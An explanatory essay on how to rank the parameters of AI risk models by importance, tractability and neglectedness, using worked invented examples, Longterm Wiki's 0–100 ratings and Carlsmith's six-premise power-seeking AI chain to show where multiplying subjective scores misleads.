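# Ranking the parameters of AI risk models by importance and tractability, and where subjective scores mislead

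## What the scores are and what they are for

An AI risk model is an explicit set of quantities and relations used to calculate the probability or size of some harm from artificial intelligence, which could range from a rise in automated fraud to human extinction. Each input of the model is a parameter. One example is the probability of misalignment, which means that an advanced AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The relations state how the parameters combine into a result. People choose the relations as well as the numbers, so two people can agree on every probability and still calculate different risks because one of them has added a step or let the danger vary with time.

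A model of this kind lets people who disagree about the total find the input they disagree about. A foundation with ten million dollars to give away, or a researcher choosing a subject for the next five years, wants to know which parameter is most worth trying to change. A common way to decide is to rate each parameter for importance and tractability, often from 0 to 100, multiply the two ratings, rank the parameters by the product, and start at the top.

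The parameter most worth studying may not be the one most worth changing. A parameter can be very uncertain and also beyond anyone's influence, in which case research on it might help people prepare but would not change its value.

### A model with two steps

Suppose that a catastrophe needs two things to happen. A developer has to deploy a misaligned system, and the people around it then have to fail to stop it in time. Write p for the chance of the deployment and q for the chance of the failure, given the deployment. Then:

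risk = p × q

With invented values of 40 per cent for p and 10 per cent for q, the risk is 4 per cent.

The importance of a parameter is how much the modelled risk changes when the parameter changes by a stated amount. If p falls by ten percentage points, to 30 per cent, the risk falls from 4 to 3 per cent. If q falls by ten points, the risk falls to zero. Per percentage point, q is therefore four times as important as p, even though p is larger. A claim about importance is incomplete unless it states the size of the change, because the comparison can depend on it. Halving either parameter, for example, reduces the risk to 2 per cent, so by that measure the two are equally important.

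Tractability, which some sources call changeability, is how far a stated effort would move a parameter. Suppose ten million dollars would lower p from 40 to 32 per cent if spent on research, or q from 10 to 9 per cent if spent on containment. The research would lower the risk to 3.2 per cent, while containment would lower it only to 3.6 per cent. The money is therefore better spent on p, even though p is less important than q per percentage point.

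Parameters should be ranked by leverage, which is how much a stated effort spent on a parameter would change the risk. In the example, leverage is 0.8 percentage points of risk per ten million dollars for p and 0.4 for q. Multiplying importance by tractability gives the same figures because both factors have units and those units are compatible. This may not hold outside such a simple example.

The invented figures are the ones a funder most needs and almost never has. Few people could say with any confidence how many percentage points ten million dollars would take off the chance that a developer deploys a misaligned system, though many could say that the problem seems "moderately tractable". A score turns that kind of looser judgement into a number on a bounded scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, whose points have no stated unit.

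Scores take minutes to produce, need no data, and let readers see very different things side by side, such as the state of interpretability research and the quality of public debate. They also require raters to commit to opinions that others can challenge. A funder with twenty candidate parameters may reasonably want a rough screen before paying for a careful estimate of any of them.

### Where the habit comes from

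Much of the vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. They compare causes, such as malaria or factory farming, by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which is roughly how little others already spend on the problem. The framework was meant for whole causes, where importance is the size of the problem. Inside a risk model, importance has to mean how strongly the result responds to one input. A larger input can easily be less important in this sense than a smaller one. In the two-step model, changing the larger probability by one percentage point changed the risk less than changing the smaller one by the same amount.

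A second source is systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a whole, such as a fishery or a city, affect each other. Its practitioners look for places where a small shift produces a large change, which the environmental scientist Donella Meadows popularized as "leverage points". The term alone does not indicate how hard the small shift is to make.

### The ratings of the Longterm Wiki

The Longterm Wiki, a website about AI and the long-term future, publishes an example of such scoring. Its "AI Transition Model" is a diagram that leads from "root factors" through "ultimate scenarios" to "ultimate outcomes". The site's *Parameter Table* lists 22 root factors in seven groups, together with nine scenarios, and rates most of them from 0 to 100 on changeability, uncertainty, impact on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster), and impact on the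 long-term trajectory of civilisation.

| Root factor | Changeability | Uncertainty | Impact on existential risk | Impact on trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI Safety | 45 | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| Lab Safety Practices | 65 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Epistemics | 25 | 55 | 40 | 65 |
| Algorithms | 20 | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| Surprise Threat Exposure | 20 | 85 | 70 | 55 |

Epistemics here means roughly how well a society finds out what is true and agrees on it. Every rating in the full table is a multiple of five, so the 0 to 100 scale has 21 steps in practice. One root factor, Compute, has no ratings, and neither do the five scenarios in which some economic, political or moral order becomes permanent.

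The project's page on the first of these factors, *Technical AI Safety*, comments briefly on each score. It describes the 45 for changeability as "Moderately tractable; may require fundamental breakthroughs" in one place and "Somewhat influenceable" in another. Neither comment mentions an amount of money or a span of time, so the score cannot be tractability as defined above, which requires the effort to be stated. The page describes the 85 for existential impact both as "Primary defense against catastrophic misalignment", which is something that lowers risk, and as "Substantial extinction risk", which sounds like a danger. The score probably means that much depends on this factor, but that reading is harder to apply to a factor such as Algorithms, where it is unclear whether the useful change would be more progress or less. The uncertainty score of 60 is also ambiguous, because it stands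 in one place for doubt about which safety approaches will work and in another for doubt about the estimates themselves.

Some of the factors also overlap. AI Governance, Governance and Governments are separate rows in three different groups, with changeability ratings of 55, 35 and 40. Someone who wants to fund better public oversight of AI would have to decide which row describes the project, and that choice alone can change the rating by up to 20 points.

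Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, is the most likely author of the ratings, though a person may have chosen or corrected some of them. Language models write the site, which its maker describes as something between an official wiki and a personal project. The maker relies heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and warns readers that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. No rating in the table has a citation. The one number labelled "Human-assigned" is a mark of 24 out of 100 for the quality of the page as a whole.

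No published procedure explains how the ratings were made. The source text that Longterm Wiki makes available for the table page, last edited on 28 January 2026, contains a heading, links to three works under the label "Similar tables elsewhere", and a command that loads the table from another file, but none of the ratings. It doesn't identify the raters or give the question they answered, and neither does the page on Technical AI Safety. The source text also has fields for the page's own tractability and neglectedness, which are terms from effective altruism, but both are empty. A second copy of the table, at another Longterm Wiki address, has the same figures in every row and doesn't explain them either.

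The site does not multiply the two columns, and its maker has called the diagram an early draft that aims more at breadth and elegance than at showing which factors matter most. The page marks four root factors as "high priority", and exactly four have an existential impact above 70, the threshold of a filter on the same page. Those four include Algorithms, despite its changeability of 20, but not Surprise Threat Exposure, which scores exactly 70. If the flag uses this threshold, it depends on importance alone, and readers who want to know where effort would do the most good have to account for changeability themselves, most obviously by multiplying the two columns.

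### What kind of number a score is

Whether multiplication makes sense depends on what the numbers mean, and here a distinction from the theory of measurement helps.

On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who came in ahead of whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing being measured, so ratios have meaning too. A four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram bag, whether the weights are given in kilograms or pounds.

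Probabilities and sums of money are on ratio scales, so the arithmetic of the two-step model raised no difficulty. Scores from 0 to 100 look like percentages but may not be on a ratio scale. For example, the table scores the changeability of Epistemics, Technical AI Safety and Lab Safety Practices at 25, 45 and 65. If these scores are on a ratio scale, a given effort would move technical safety 1.8 times as far as it would move epistemics. If they are on an interval scale, technical safety is ahead of epistemics by the same margin by which laboratory practices are ahead of technical safety. If they are on an ordinal scale, they show only that laboratory practices are the easiest of the three to change and epistemics the hardest. The ratio reading also needs a common measure of distance. Probabilities move in percentage points, but it is hard to say what one point of epistemics would be, or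 how to compare it with one point of technical safety.

The order of the scores is sometimes enough to rank two factors. Technical AI Safety scores higher than Epistemics on both changeability and existential impact, so anyone who accepts both orderings, and accepts that leverage grows with each, has a reason to put it first without multiplying anything. But compared with Lab Safety Practices, Technical AI Safety scores higher on impact (85 to 50) and lower on changeability (45 to 65). To choose between those two, a funder must know how much extra impact makes up for a given loss of changeability, and can't learn that from the order alone. Most decisions for which anyone would want a ranking are of this second kind, because people rarely need a formula to choose a factor that is ahead on everything.

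Three questions therefore need separate answers. If importance and tractability were known exactly, would their product be the right quantity for a funder to maximise? Do the scores that people and language models give measure those two factors, or something vaguer, such as how prominent or alarming a subject is? And can a funder trust the resulting ranking? Rough scores may still put the best option near the top, but small errors may be enough to reorder entries with similar scores.

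## When multiplying importance by tractability is right

If a funder knew importance and tractability exactly, their product would be the right quantity to maximise, as long as the effort was small and moved only one parameter. This follows from the chain rule, a basic result of calculus about quantities that affect each other in sequence. Here effort changes a parameter, and the parameter changes the risk:

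change in risk per unit of effort = (change in risk per unit of the parameter) × (change in the parameter per unit of effort)

The first factor on the right-hand side is importance and the second is tractability. The parameter's unit cancels because it is in the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. For example, if importance is in percentage points of risk per point of the parameter, and tractability is in points of the parameter per ten million dollars, their product is leverage, in percentage points of risk per ten million dollars.

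With new invented values, the two-step model has a 50 per cent chance of the deployment (a) and a 10 per cent chance of a failure to stop it (b), so the risk is 5 per cent. In this example, ten million dollars would lower a by 4 percentage points or b by half a percentage point.

| | a (deployment) | b (failure to stop it) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50% | 10% |
| Importance (points of risk per point of the parameter) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
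| Tractability (points of the parameter per $10 million) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Leverage (points of risk per $10 million) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The importance of a is 0.1 because preventing a deployment matters only in the 10 per cent of cases where people would have failed to stop the system. So b is five times as important as a, but, as in the earlier example, the money does more good when spent on the less important parameter.

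Funding both programmes lowers a to 46 per cent and b to 9.5 per cent, which leaves a risk of 4.37 per cent. The reduction is 0.63 percentage points. Adding the programmes' separate reductions gives 0.65 because it counts twice the catastrophes that either programme alone would have prevented.

Measuring importance and tractability in different units can reverse the ranking. Ten million dollars lowers a by 8 per cent of its starting value and b by 5 per cent. Proportionally, a and b are equally important, as the earlier pair were, because a fall of one per cent in either lowers the risk by one per cent. (Economists call this ratio of percentage changes an elasticity, and models with more structure give unequal ones.) The parameter a therefore scores higher by 8 to 5, the same ratio as 0.4 to 0.25. But if a rater measures importance in points and tractability in proportions, the products become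 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for a and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for b, and the rater recommends the wrong programme. Scores from 0 to 100 don't prevent this mistake, because raters don't have to say which kind of change they mean.

### Where neglectedness comes in

Effective altruists usually multiply three factors rather than two. The definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* fit together like this:

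good done per dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per dollar)

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, calls these factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, and credits the grant-maker Coefficient Giving with the original framework. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University used the same decomposition in a talk (Cotton-Barratt, 2016). He started from the value of a little extra work and inserted terms that cancel out, a step he called "mathematically trivial". He thought it worthwhile because the separate pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. For example, a funder can often find out what a field already spends, and may have some idea of what twice as much would achieve, without any direct sense of what one more dollar would do.

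The three-factor method gives the same answer as the two-factor method when the factors are applied consistently. Suppose the problem is the deployment of misaligned systems. Solving all of it would lower *a* from 50 per cent to zero and remove 5 points of risk, so solving one per cent of it removes 0.05 points. An extra ten million dollars lowers *a* by 4 points, which solves 8 per cent of the problem. If the field spends 50 million dollars a year, the extra ten million is a 20 per cent increase, so each one per cent increase solves 0.4 per cent of the problem. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.4 points, as before.

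Now suppose that the field spends 200 million dollars a year, but that another ten million would still lower a by 4 points. Spending rises by only 5 per cent, each 1 per cent increase solves 1.6 per cent of the problem, and 0.05 × 1.6 × 5 is again 0.4, so the size of the field doesn't affect the result. Existing spending is useful evidence about what extra money will achieve, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. But once someone has estimated what the extra money will achieve, there is no need to include neglectedness as a separate factor.

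Raters can therefore count neglectedness twice, by judging a subject tractable because few people work on it and then multiplying by a separate neglectedness score. In the example, the field with 50 million dollars would score four times as high as the field with 200 million, although the next ten million dollars does equal good in each. 80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting, and gives this as a reason for the exact definitions. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that the product of the three factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but doubts that people usually apply them that way. For an AI risk model, the simplest protection is to define tractability per dollar and leave neglectedness out.

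Unlike most ratings, the scores that 80,000 Hours attaches to these definitions have stated meanings. A solvability score of 6 means that doubling the direct effort on a problem would solve 10 per cent of it, and a score of 4 means that it would solve 1 per cent. On each of the three scales, a difference of two points means a factor of ten. Users add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. They can also convert a total back into an effect, with a total of 28 corresponding to one extra person reducing existential risk by 0.001 per cent.

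Even with these definitions, 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less between two problems as a close call. It is reasonably confident in the order only when the difference is at least four points, which is a factor of a hundred. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to outrank broad ones, as malaria outranks global health. Someone who wants a subject to rank highly can therefore improve its score by defining it narrowly, and someone dividing an AI risk model into parameters can do the same.

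### How much tractability can vary

Solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score because it depends on the future. Knowing how much it can differ between problems would help, and there is an argument that the differences are fairly modest.

In an essay on research problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt supposed that a field has spent an amount z so far, and that there is a probability P of a solution by the time total spending reaches some larger amount y. If each doubling of spending between z and y is equally likely to bring the solution, an extra dollar today buys a chance of success of k/z, where

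k = P / ln(y/z)

Here 1/z is the neglectedness of the problem, k is its tractability, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time the number inside it doubles. The logarithm makes k insensitive to errors in estimating the remaining work. If there is an even chance of success before the field has spent a thousand times as much as today, k is about 0.07. If the multiple is a million, k is about 0.036, so a funder who misjudges the remaining work by a factor of a thousand gets the tractability wrong by only a factor of two.

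Cotton-Barratt applied a version of the formula to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, benefits of $1 trillion a year, and an even chance of success by the time spending had grown a hundredfold. This gave an expected benefit of about $22 per dollar spent. If he had assumed a ten-thousandfold increase instead, the benefit would have been about $11 per dollar. He concluded that this part of tractability rarely changes an answer by more than a factor of about ten. He made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and those that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

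Returns that follow this pattern are logarithmic: each doubling of resources produces about the same expected progress. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that whole fields should often have logarithmic returns too. He imagined a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with how useful the solutions are. Each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems as the one before it. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each range therefore yields about the same benefit as the last but takes ten times the resources.

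The pattern weakens if researchers work on everything in parallel. In a field of 100 equally useful problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, he found that the value of extra work fell by a factor of about 1.4 when total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units. With logarithmic returns, the factor would have been 2. With 200 such problems, he found a factor of 1.9.

Logarithmic returns roughly limit how much tractability can vary. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a benchmark problem would solve 10 per cent of it. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and people rarely leave such an opportunity alone when the stakes are high. Solving 10 per cent of a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A thousandfold increase would probably solve more than 10 per cent of most solvable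 problems. If both judgements are right, most problems that a funder would consider lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. The 80,000 Hours rubrics allow for a hundred-million-fold range in scale and a millionfold range in neglectedness, so someone who dismisses a huge, neglected problem as a thousand times less tractable than the alternatives needs a specific reason.

Some work has a constant cost per unit. If securing one laboratory costs a million dollars, for example, securing fifty might cost about fifty million. In other cases nobody has a plausible approach, so more money would mostly pay for people to look for one. A subject may also be neglected because earlier funders examined it and found nothing to support, in which case its neglect is evidence of low tractability. Cotton-Barratt expected the logarithmic approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and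 wherever one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Oesterheld argued that early spending can even have increasing returns, because a new field has to learn what works, specialise and grow to an efficient size (quoted under *A cause can be too neglected*). Many of the subjects in an AI risk model are young enough for this to matter.

The hundredfold limit also applies to progress per doubling, and a doubling may cost one million dollars in one field and a billion in another. Tractability per dollar, which funders need, can therefore vary by much more than a hundredfold. The scores in use leave little room for either kind of variation. The changeability ratings of the five Longterm Wiki factors shown earlier run from 20 to 65, so as multipliers they differ by little more than threefold.

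### Importance over what range

A one-point change may be large for one parameter and trivial for another. Suppose well-informed people put a between 20 and 80 per cent and b between 8 and 12 per cent. A parameter's swing is the change in risk when it moves from one end of its stated range to the other. The swing of a is 6 points with b held at 10 per cent, and the swing of b is 2 points with a held at 50 per cent. Measured by swing, a is three times as important as b, although b is five times as important per point. If people disagreed more about b and put it between 2 and 30 per cent, its swing would be 14 points, and b would be more important by both measures.

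Decision analysts met this problem when weighing objectives against each other. A person choosing between jobs can't sensibly say whether salary matters more than commuting time without knowing whether the salaries differ by a few hundred pounds or by half. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defined a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another, which requires an amount for each objective. Parnell and Trainor (2009) wrote in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that "there is no mathematical definition of importance weights" assigned without regard to range.

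Their reason lies in the formula that most such analyses use. An analyst scores each attribute of an option, such as the salary of a job, on a scale from its worst level to its best, multiplies that score by a weight, and adds up the results. The weight represents how much it is worth to move the attribute from its worst level to its best. If the analyst narrows the range of one attribute and leaves the others alone, that attribute's weight has to fall. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* treats this as the standard that weights should meet, although people in its experiments ignored the range when asked simply how important something was.

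Swing weighting makes raters consider how much each measure can vary. The rater imagines an option with every measure at its worst level, decides which one they would most like to raise to its best, and then judges the other improvements against that one. Parnell and Trainor, who taught systems engineering at the United States Military Academy, reported that students would say they understood this and then go back to rating by intuitive importance, especially for measures they thought they knew well. So they designed a grid with importance along one side and range of variation along the other. If one measure is at least as high as another on both, and higher on one, it must get the larger weight. The grid doesn't determine whether a very important measure with a small range should get more weight than a less important one with a large range, so somebody has to make that trade-off explicitly.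 Even defining the levels of the grid for a study of American army bases took three experienced analysts several hours.

The swing in an AI risk model comes from the model rather than from anyone's preferences, but it also needs a stated range. If the range reflects how much experts disagree, the swing shows where research would most reduce uncertainty about the risk. If the range reflects how far ten million dollars could move each parameter, the swing is 0.4 points for a and 0.25 for b. These figures are already the leverage, so a rater who scores importance with this range in mind and then multiplies by tractability counts tractability twice.

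### Where the product fails

The chain rule is exact only for very small changes. Suppose that a hundred million dollars would lower a by 40 points or b by 5 points. Alone, the first programme would reduce the risk by 4 points and the second by 2.5, which adds up to more than the whole risk of 5 per cent. Together they would reduce it by 4.5 points, to 0.5 per cent.

Progress on one parameter also changes the importance of the other. If other funders bring a down to 20 per cent, a point off b is worth 0.2 points of risk instead of 0.5. Leverage shows where the next sum of money should go, but it has to be recalculated along the way to show where the whole budget should go. Cotton-Barratt illustrated the same distinction with two gold deposits. The first person should perhaps go to a small deposit that is easy to reach, and the next ten to a larger one that is harder to dig, so the priority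 depends on how many people there are to send.

Thresholds cause a different failure. Suppose an agreement on AI takes effect once ten countries ratify it, and eight have. Persuading one more country changes nothing by itself, so the product is zero, yet persuading two would bring the agreement into force. The problem is less severe when nobody knows where the threshold is, because each step might be the decisive one. Cotton-Barratt's formula for research depends on this uncertainty, because every extra dollar has some expected value when the solution arrives all at once but at an unknown point.

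Many efforts also move several parameters. Suppose research makes it easier both to notice misalignment before deployment and to stop a system afterwards, so that ten million dollars lowers a by 3 points and b by 0.4 points. It reduces risk by 0.3 points through a and 0.2 points through b, less than the 0.4 and 0.25 points that the specialised programmes achieve. But its combined effect, after a small deduction for overlap, is 0.49 points, which is more than either specialised programme achieves. A funder who ranks parameters and then looks for the best project under the top one would miss it. The chain rule still works if the funder adds up each project's effects through every parameter, which means ranking projects instead of parameters.

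Parameters can also be high or low together. Suppose misalignment is either hard or easy to prevent, with equal probability. If it is hard, a is 80 per cent and b is 18 per cent, because a system that deceives its developers is also difficult to stop. If it is easy, a is 20 per cent and b is 2 per cent. The averages are still 50 and 10 per cent, but the risk is 7.4 per cent rather than their product, 5 per cent, because the two steps tend to go wrong in the same circumstances.

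The effect on leverage can be much larger. Suppose ten million dollars lowers a by 8 points in one of the two cases and by nothing in the other, so the average reduction is still 4 points. Multiplying the averages gives a risk reduction of 0.4 points. The true figure is 0.08 if the spending lowers a only when misalignment is easy to prevent, and 0.72 if it does so only in the hard case. A research programme that succeeds only where there was little danger could therefore reduce risk by only a ninth as much as one that succeeds only where the danger was high, even if both have the same average tractability.

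Finally, we may not know whether a programme will raise or lower a parameter. Better understanding of how AI systems work could help developers make them safer, or help them build more powerful ones sooner. Suppose that a programme has a 70 per cent chance of lowering a by 4 points and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by 4 points. The expected reduction is 1.6 points, and the leverage is 0.16, which is below the 0.25 for b. The programme has more leverage than spending on b only if its chance of lowering a is above about 81 per cent. A changeability score that starts at zero cannot record harm, and a rater who is asked only how far a parameter could move has no reason to consider uncertainty about the direction.

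### What an average can hide

A single probability can make a parameter look easier to change than it is. Let p now be the chance that developers succeed in preventing misalignment, and suppose that this chance is logistic in effort, which means that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The curve is S-shaped. Effort makes little difference when success is very unlikely or almost certain, and most difference in between. In suitable units, its slope is

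p × (1 − p)

At 50 per cent the slope is 0.25. At 1 per cent or 99 per cent it is 0.0099.

Two people may both put the chance of success at 50 per cent and mean different things. One thinks the outcome is finely balanced. The other thinks the problem is either almost trivial or almost hopeless but can't tell which, so their 50 per cent is an average of 99 and 1 per cent. If the second person is right, the slope is 0.0099 in either case, and a small effort achieves about 1/25 as much as it would if the outcome were finely balanced.

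| What an estimate of 50% stands for | Slope | How many times harder to move than a true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 0.25 | 1 |
| Either 25% or 75% | 0.1875 | 1.3 |
| Either 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| Either 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

Moderate doubt about the true chance hardly matters, and most of the loss comes when that chance is close to 0 or 100 per cent. The figure of 25 also holds only for small efforts. A programme large enough to multiply the odds by 99 would raise a true 50 per cent to 99 per cent, a gain of 49 points. It would raise 1 per cent to 50 per cent, or 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent, for an average gain of about 25 points. So a very large funder loses about half the benefit, while a small one loses nearly all of it. The logistic curve is also an assumption, and a problem that looks hopeless might respond to a new idea in a way no smooth curve describes.

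Someone who thinks the chance of preventing misalignment is either 1 or 99 per cent has a reason to fund research into which it is, even though the research would not change that chance. Lowering the probability that people can't stop a misaligned system by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.99 points if prevention will almost certainly fail, but by only 0.01 points if it will almost certainly work. A funder could use the answer to decide whether to spend on containment or on something other than AI misalignment.

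## What calculations with AI risk models show about importance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains one of the best-known models of AI risk. He considered AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic position and outperform people at tasks that bring power, and estimated how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His model has six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe.

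| | Premise | Probability | Points of risk per point of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 0.079 |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 0.064 |
| 3 | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 0.128 |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 0.079 |
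| 5 | They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 0.128 |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.054 |

The product is 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, apparently without publishing new probabilities for the premises, so we can't tell from the new total alone which premises he had come to find more likely. Raising premise 3 to 80 per cent would double the risk, and so would raising each of the first five premises by about 15 per cent of its value. In the first case, taking a percentage point off premise 3 would lower the risk by as much as before, while taking a point off any other premise would lower it by twice as much. In the second, taking a point off any of the first five would lower the risk by about 1.7 times as much as before. Two people can therefore agree on the total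 risk but disagree about which premise it would be most useful to reduce.

### Four measures on one chain

The last column of the table measures importance by the derivative, as the two-step model did. In a chain like this one, the derivative equals the total divided by the premise's own probability, so the least likely premises are the most important. Adding one percentage point to a premise raises its probability by a fortieth if it starts at 40 per cent, but only by a ninety-fifth if it starts at 95. By this measure, premises 3 and 5 tie for first place and premise 6 comes last.

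Elasticity, which compares proportional changes, can't rank the premises because it is 1 for every premise, as it was for both steps of the earlier model. But this holds only if each parameter is the chance that a premise is true. If the parameter is instead the chance that premise 3 is false, raising it by one per cent of its value, from 60 to 60.6 per cent, lowers the risk by 1.5 per cent. Doing the same for premise 6, from 5 to 5.05 per cent, lowers the risk by only 0.05 per cent. Six parameters that were equally important now differ by a factor of almost 30, although the underlying estimates are unchanged.

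The third measure, the swing, needs a range for each premise. The ranges below are invented, and each has Carlsmith's probability at its centre.

| Premise | Range | Swing (points of risk) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feasible by 2070) | 35–95% | 4.7 | 22% |
| 2 (incentives) | 70–90% | 1.3 | 2% |
| 3 (alignment is harder) | 30–50% | 2.6 | 6% |
| 4 (great damage) | 50–80% | 2.4 | 5% |
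| 5 (disempowerment) | 10–70% | 7.7 | 57% |
| 6 (catastrophe) | 91–99% | 0.4 | 0.2% |

Premise 1 has a smaller derivative than premise 3 but a larger swing, because its range is three times as wide. Premises 3 and 5 have the same derivative but very different swings.

To calculate the share of variance, an analyst first decides how likely each value in a premise's range is. The table assumes that all values are equally likely and that the premises vary independently. A computer then draws a value for every premise, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The results vary, and their variance is the average squared distance from their mean. The share belonging to premise 5 is the part of that variance which would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of premise 5. Statisticians call it a first-order Sobol index:

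share = variance of (average risk given the premise) ÷ variance of risk

The shares in the table add up to 92 per cent. The other 8 per cent comes from combinations of premises, because an unusually high value of one matters more when another is high too.

Rank correlation is an alternative that needs less computation. The analyst sorts the simulated results by risk, sorts them again by the value of one parameter, and measures how well the two orders agree. The correlation is close to 1 when high values of the parameter nearly always go with high risk. The method works well when risk rises steadily with the parameter, but it can miss a parameter if risk is highest at its middle values.

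The premises rank in the same order by swing and by share of variance here because both measures use the same ranges. But the two rankings can easily differ, since the swing depends only on the ends of the range, while the variance also depends on how likely the ends are. If there were a 90 per cent chance that premise 5 was exactly 40 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it lay elsewhere in its range, its swing would still be 7.7 points, but its share of the variance would fall from 57 to 13 per cent. Premise 1 would then have the largest share, at 51 per cent.

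Proportional ranges also matter more for variance than for the swing. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so in a chain of independent premises the one with the widest spread in logarithms contributes most to the variance of the logarithm of the risk. A range of 4 to 40 per cent covers a factor of ten, while a range of 20 to 80 per cent covers more percentage points but only a factor of four. If two premises in Carlsmith's chain had these ranges and both were set at 40 per cent, the second would have the larger swing, 7.7 points to 4.6, but the first would contribute more to the variance.

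### What to study and what to change

If a premise accounts for a large share of the variance, that is a reason to study it, but not necessarily to spend money on changing it. Decision analysts distinguish the value of information from the value of control. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. The value of control is how much better things turn out if the decision-maker can change the parameter.

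A funder with ten million dollars might have to choose between two programmes. One would lower the probability of premise 5 by 2 percentage points, which removes 0.26 points of risk. The other would remove 0.20 points of an equally bad risk from engineered pandemics. The funder believes that the probability of premise 1, the feasibility of the technology by 2070, is equally likely to be 35 or 95 per cent. At 35 per cent, the AI programme removes only 0.14 points, because there is less risk to reduce. At 95 per cent, it removes 0.38 points.

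Without further research, the funder should choose the AI programme. If research could settle premise 1 first, the funder would switch to pandemics if the answer was 35 per cent, and would gain 0.06 points by switching. That answer has a 50 per cent chance, so the research is worth about 0.03 points. If the pandemic programme removed only 0.10 points, no answer would change the choice, and the research would be worth nothing to this funder, however much of the variance premise 1 accounts for.

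The funder probably can't control premise 1, since ten million dollars will hardly affect when such systems become affordable. People roughly agree about premise 3 in the invented figures, so there is little to learn about it, but lowering it by a point removes more risk than lowering premise 1 by a point. The derivative is therefore relevant to control, while the swing can be relevant to either control or learning, depending on the range.

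### Why more uncertainty seems to lower the risk

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in Analytica, a program that displays models as diagrams. Users can set the six probabilities themselves or use those of reviewers who assessed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The reviewers' answers imply a median risk of 9.15 per cent, with large differences between individuals. A few were reluctant to accept the six steps at all.

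The modellers then treated the reviewers' disagreement as a source of uncertainty. They fitted a curve to the spread of answers for each of the six premises and used software to combine the curves. In the resulting distribution, about 10 per cent of experts would put the risk above 17 per cent, and about 5 per cent above 27 per cent.

When the team started from Carlsmith's own figures and made all six premises more uncertain, the median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75. It would be strange if knowing less made the world safer, and the article explains why it doesn't. Imagine just two premises, each equally likely to be 10 or 70 per cent. The four possible products are 1, 7, 7 and 49 per cent. Their median is 7 per cent, but their average is 16, which is exactly what two premises of 40 per cent would give. In general, for two uncertain quantities x and y,

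average of x × y = (average of x × average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much x and y tend to be high or low together, and is zero if they vary independently. So uncertainty about independent premises spreads out the possible totals without changing their average. Most of the totals are low, and a few are very high. A funder who wants to minimise expected harm should use the average.

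If survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on a chain of conditions, the median overstates the average risk instead of understating it. Suppose survival requires two safeguards, and each is equally likely to have a 10 or a 70 per cent chance of working. The median chance of survival is then 7 per cent and the average is 16, so the median risk is 93 per cent and the average is 84. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites Nate Soares as holding a view of this kind, in which many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader who looks only at medians would conclude that uncertainty lowers the risk in Carlsmith's model and raises it in Soares's.

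The article doesn't rank the premises, though a user can find the swing of each by moving its slider. It adds a parameter that Carlsmith's chain lacks, the weight given to general considerations such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. Users rate how much risk each consideration implies, from 0 to 1, and then choose how much these ratings count relative to the chain. If the chain gives 5 per cent and the general considerations give 25, the weighted average is 10 per cent when the chain counts three times as heavily and 15 per cent when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give the general considerations more influence than the default setting does. This choice can move the total by more than a plausible change in most of the premises would, but no funder can reduce the danger by changing the weights.

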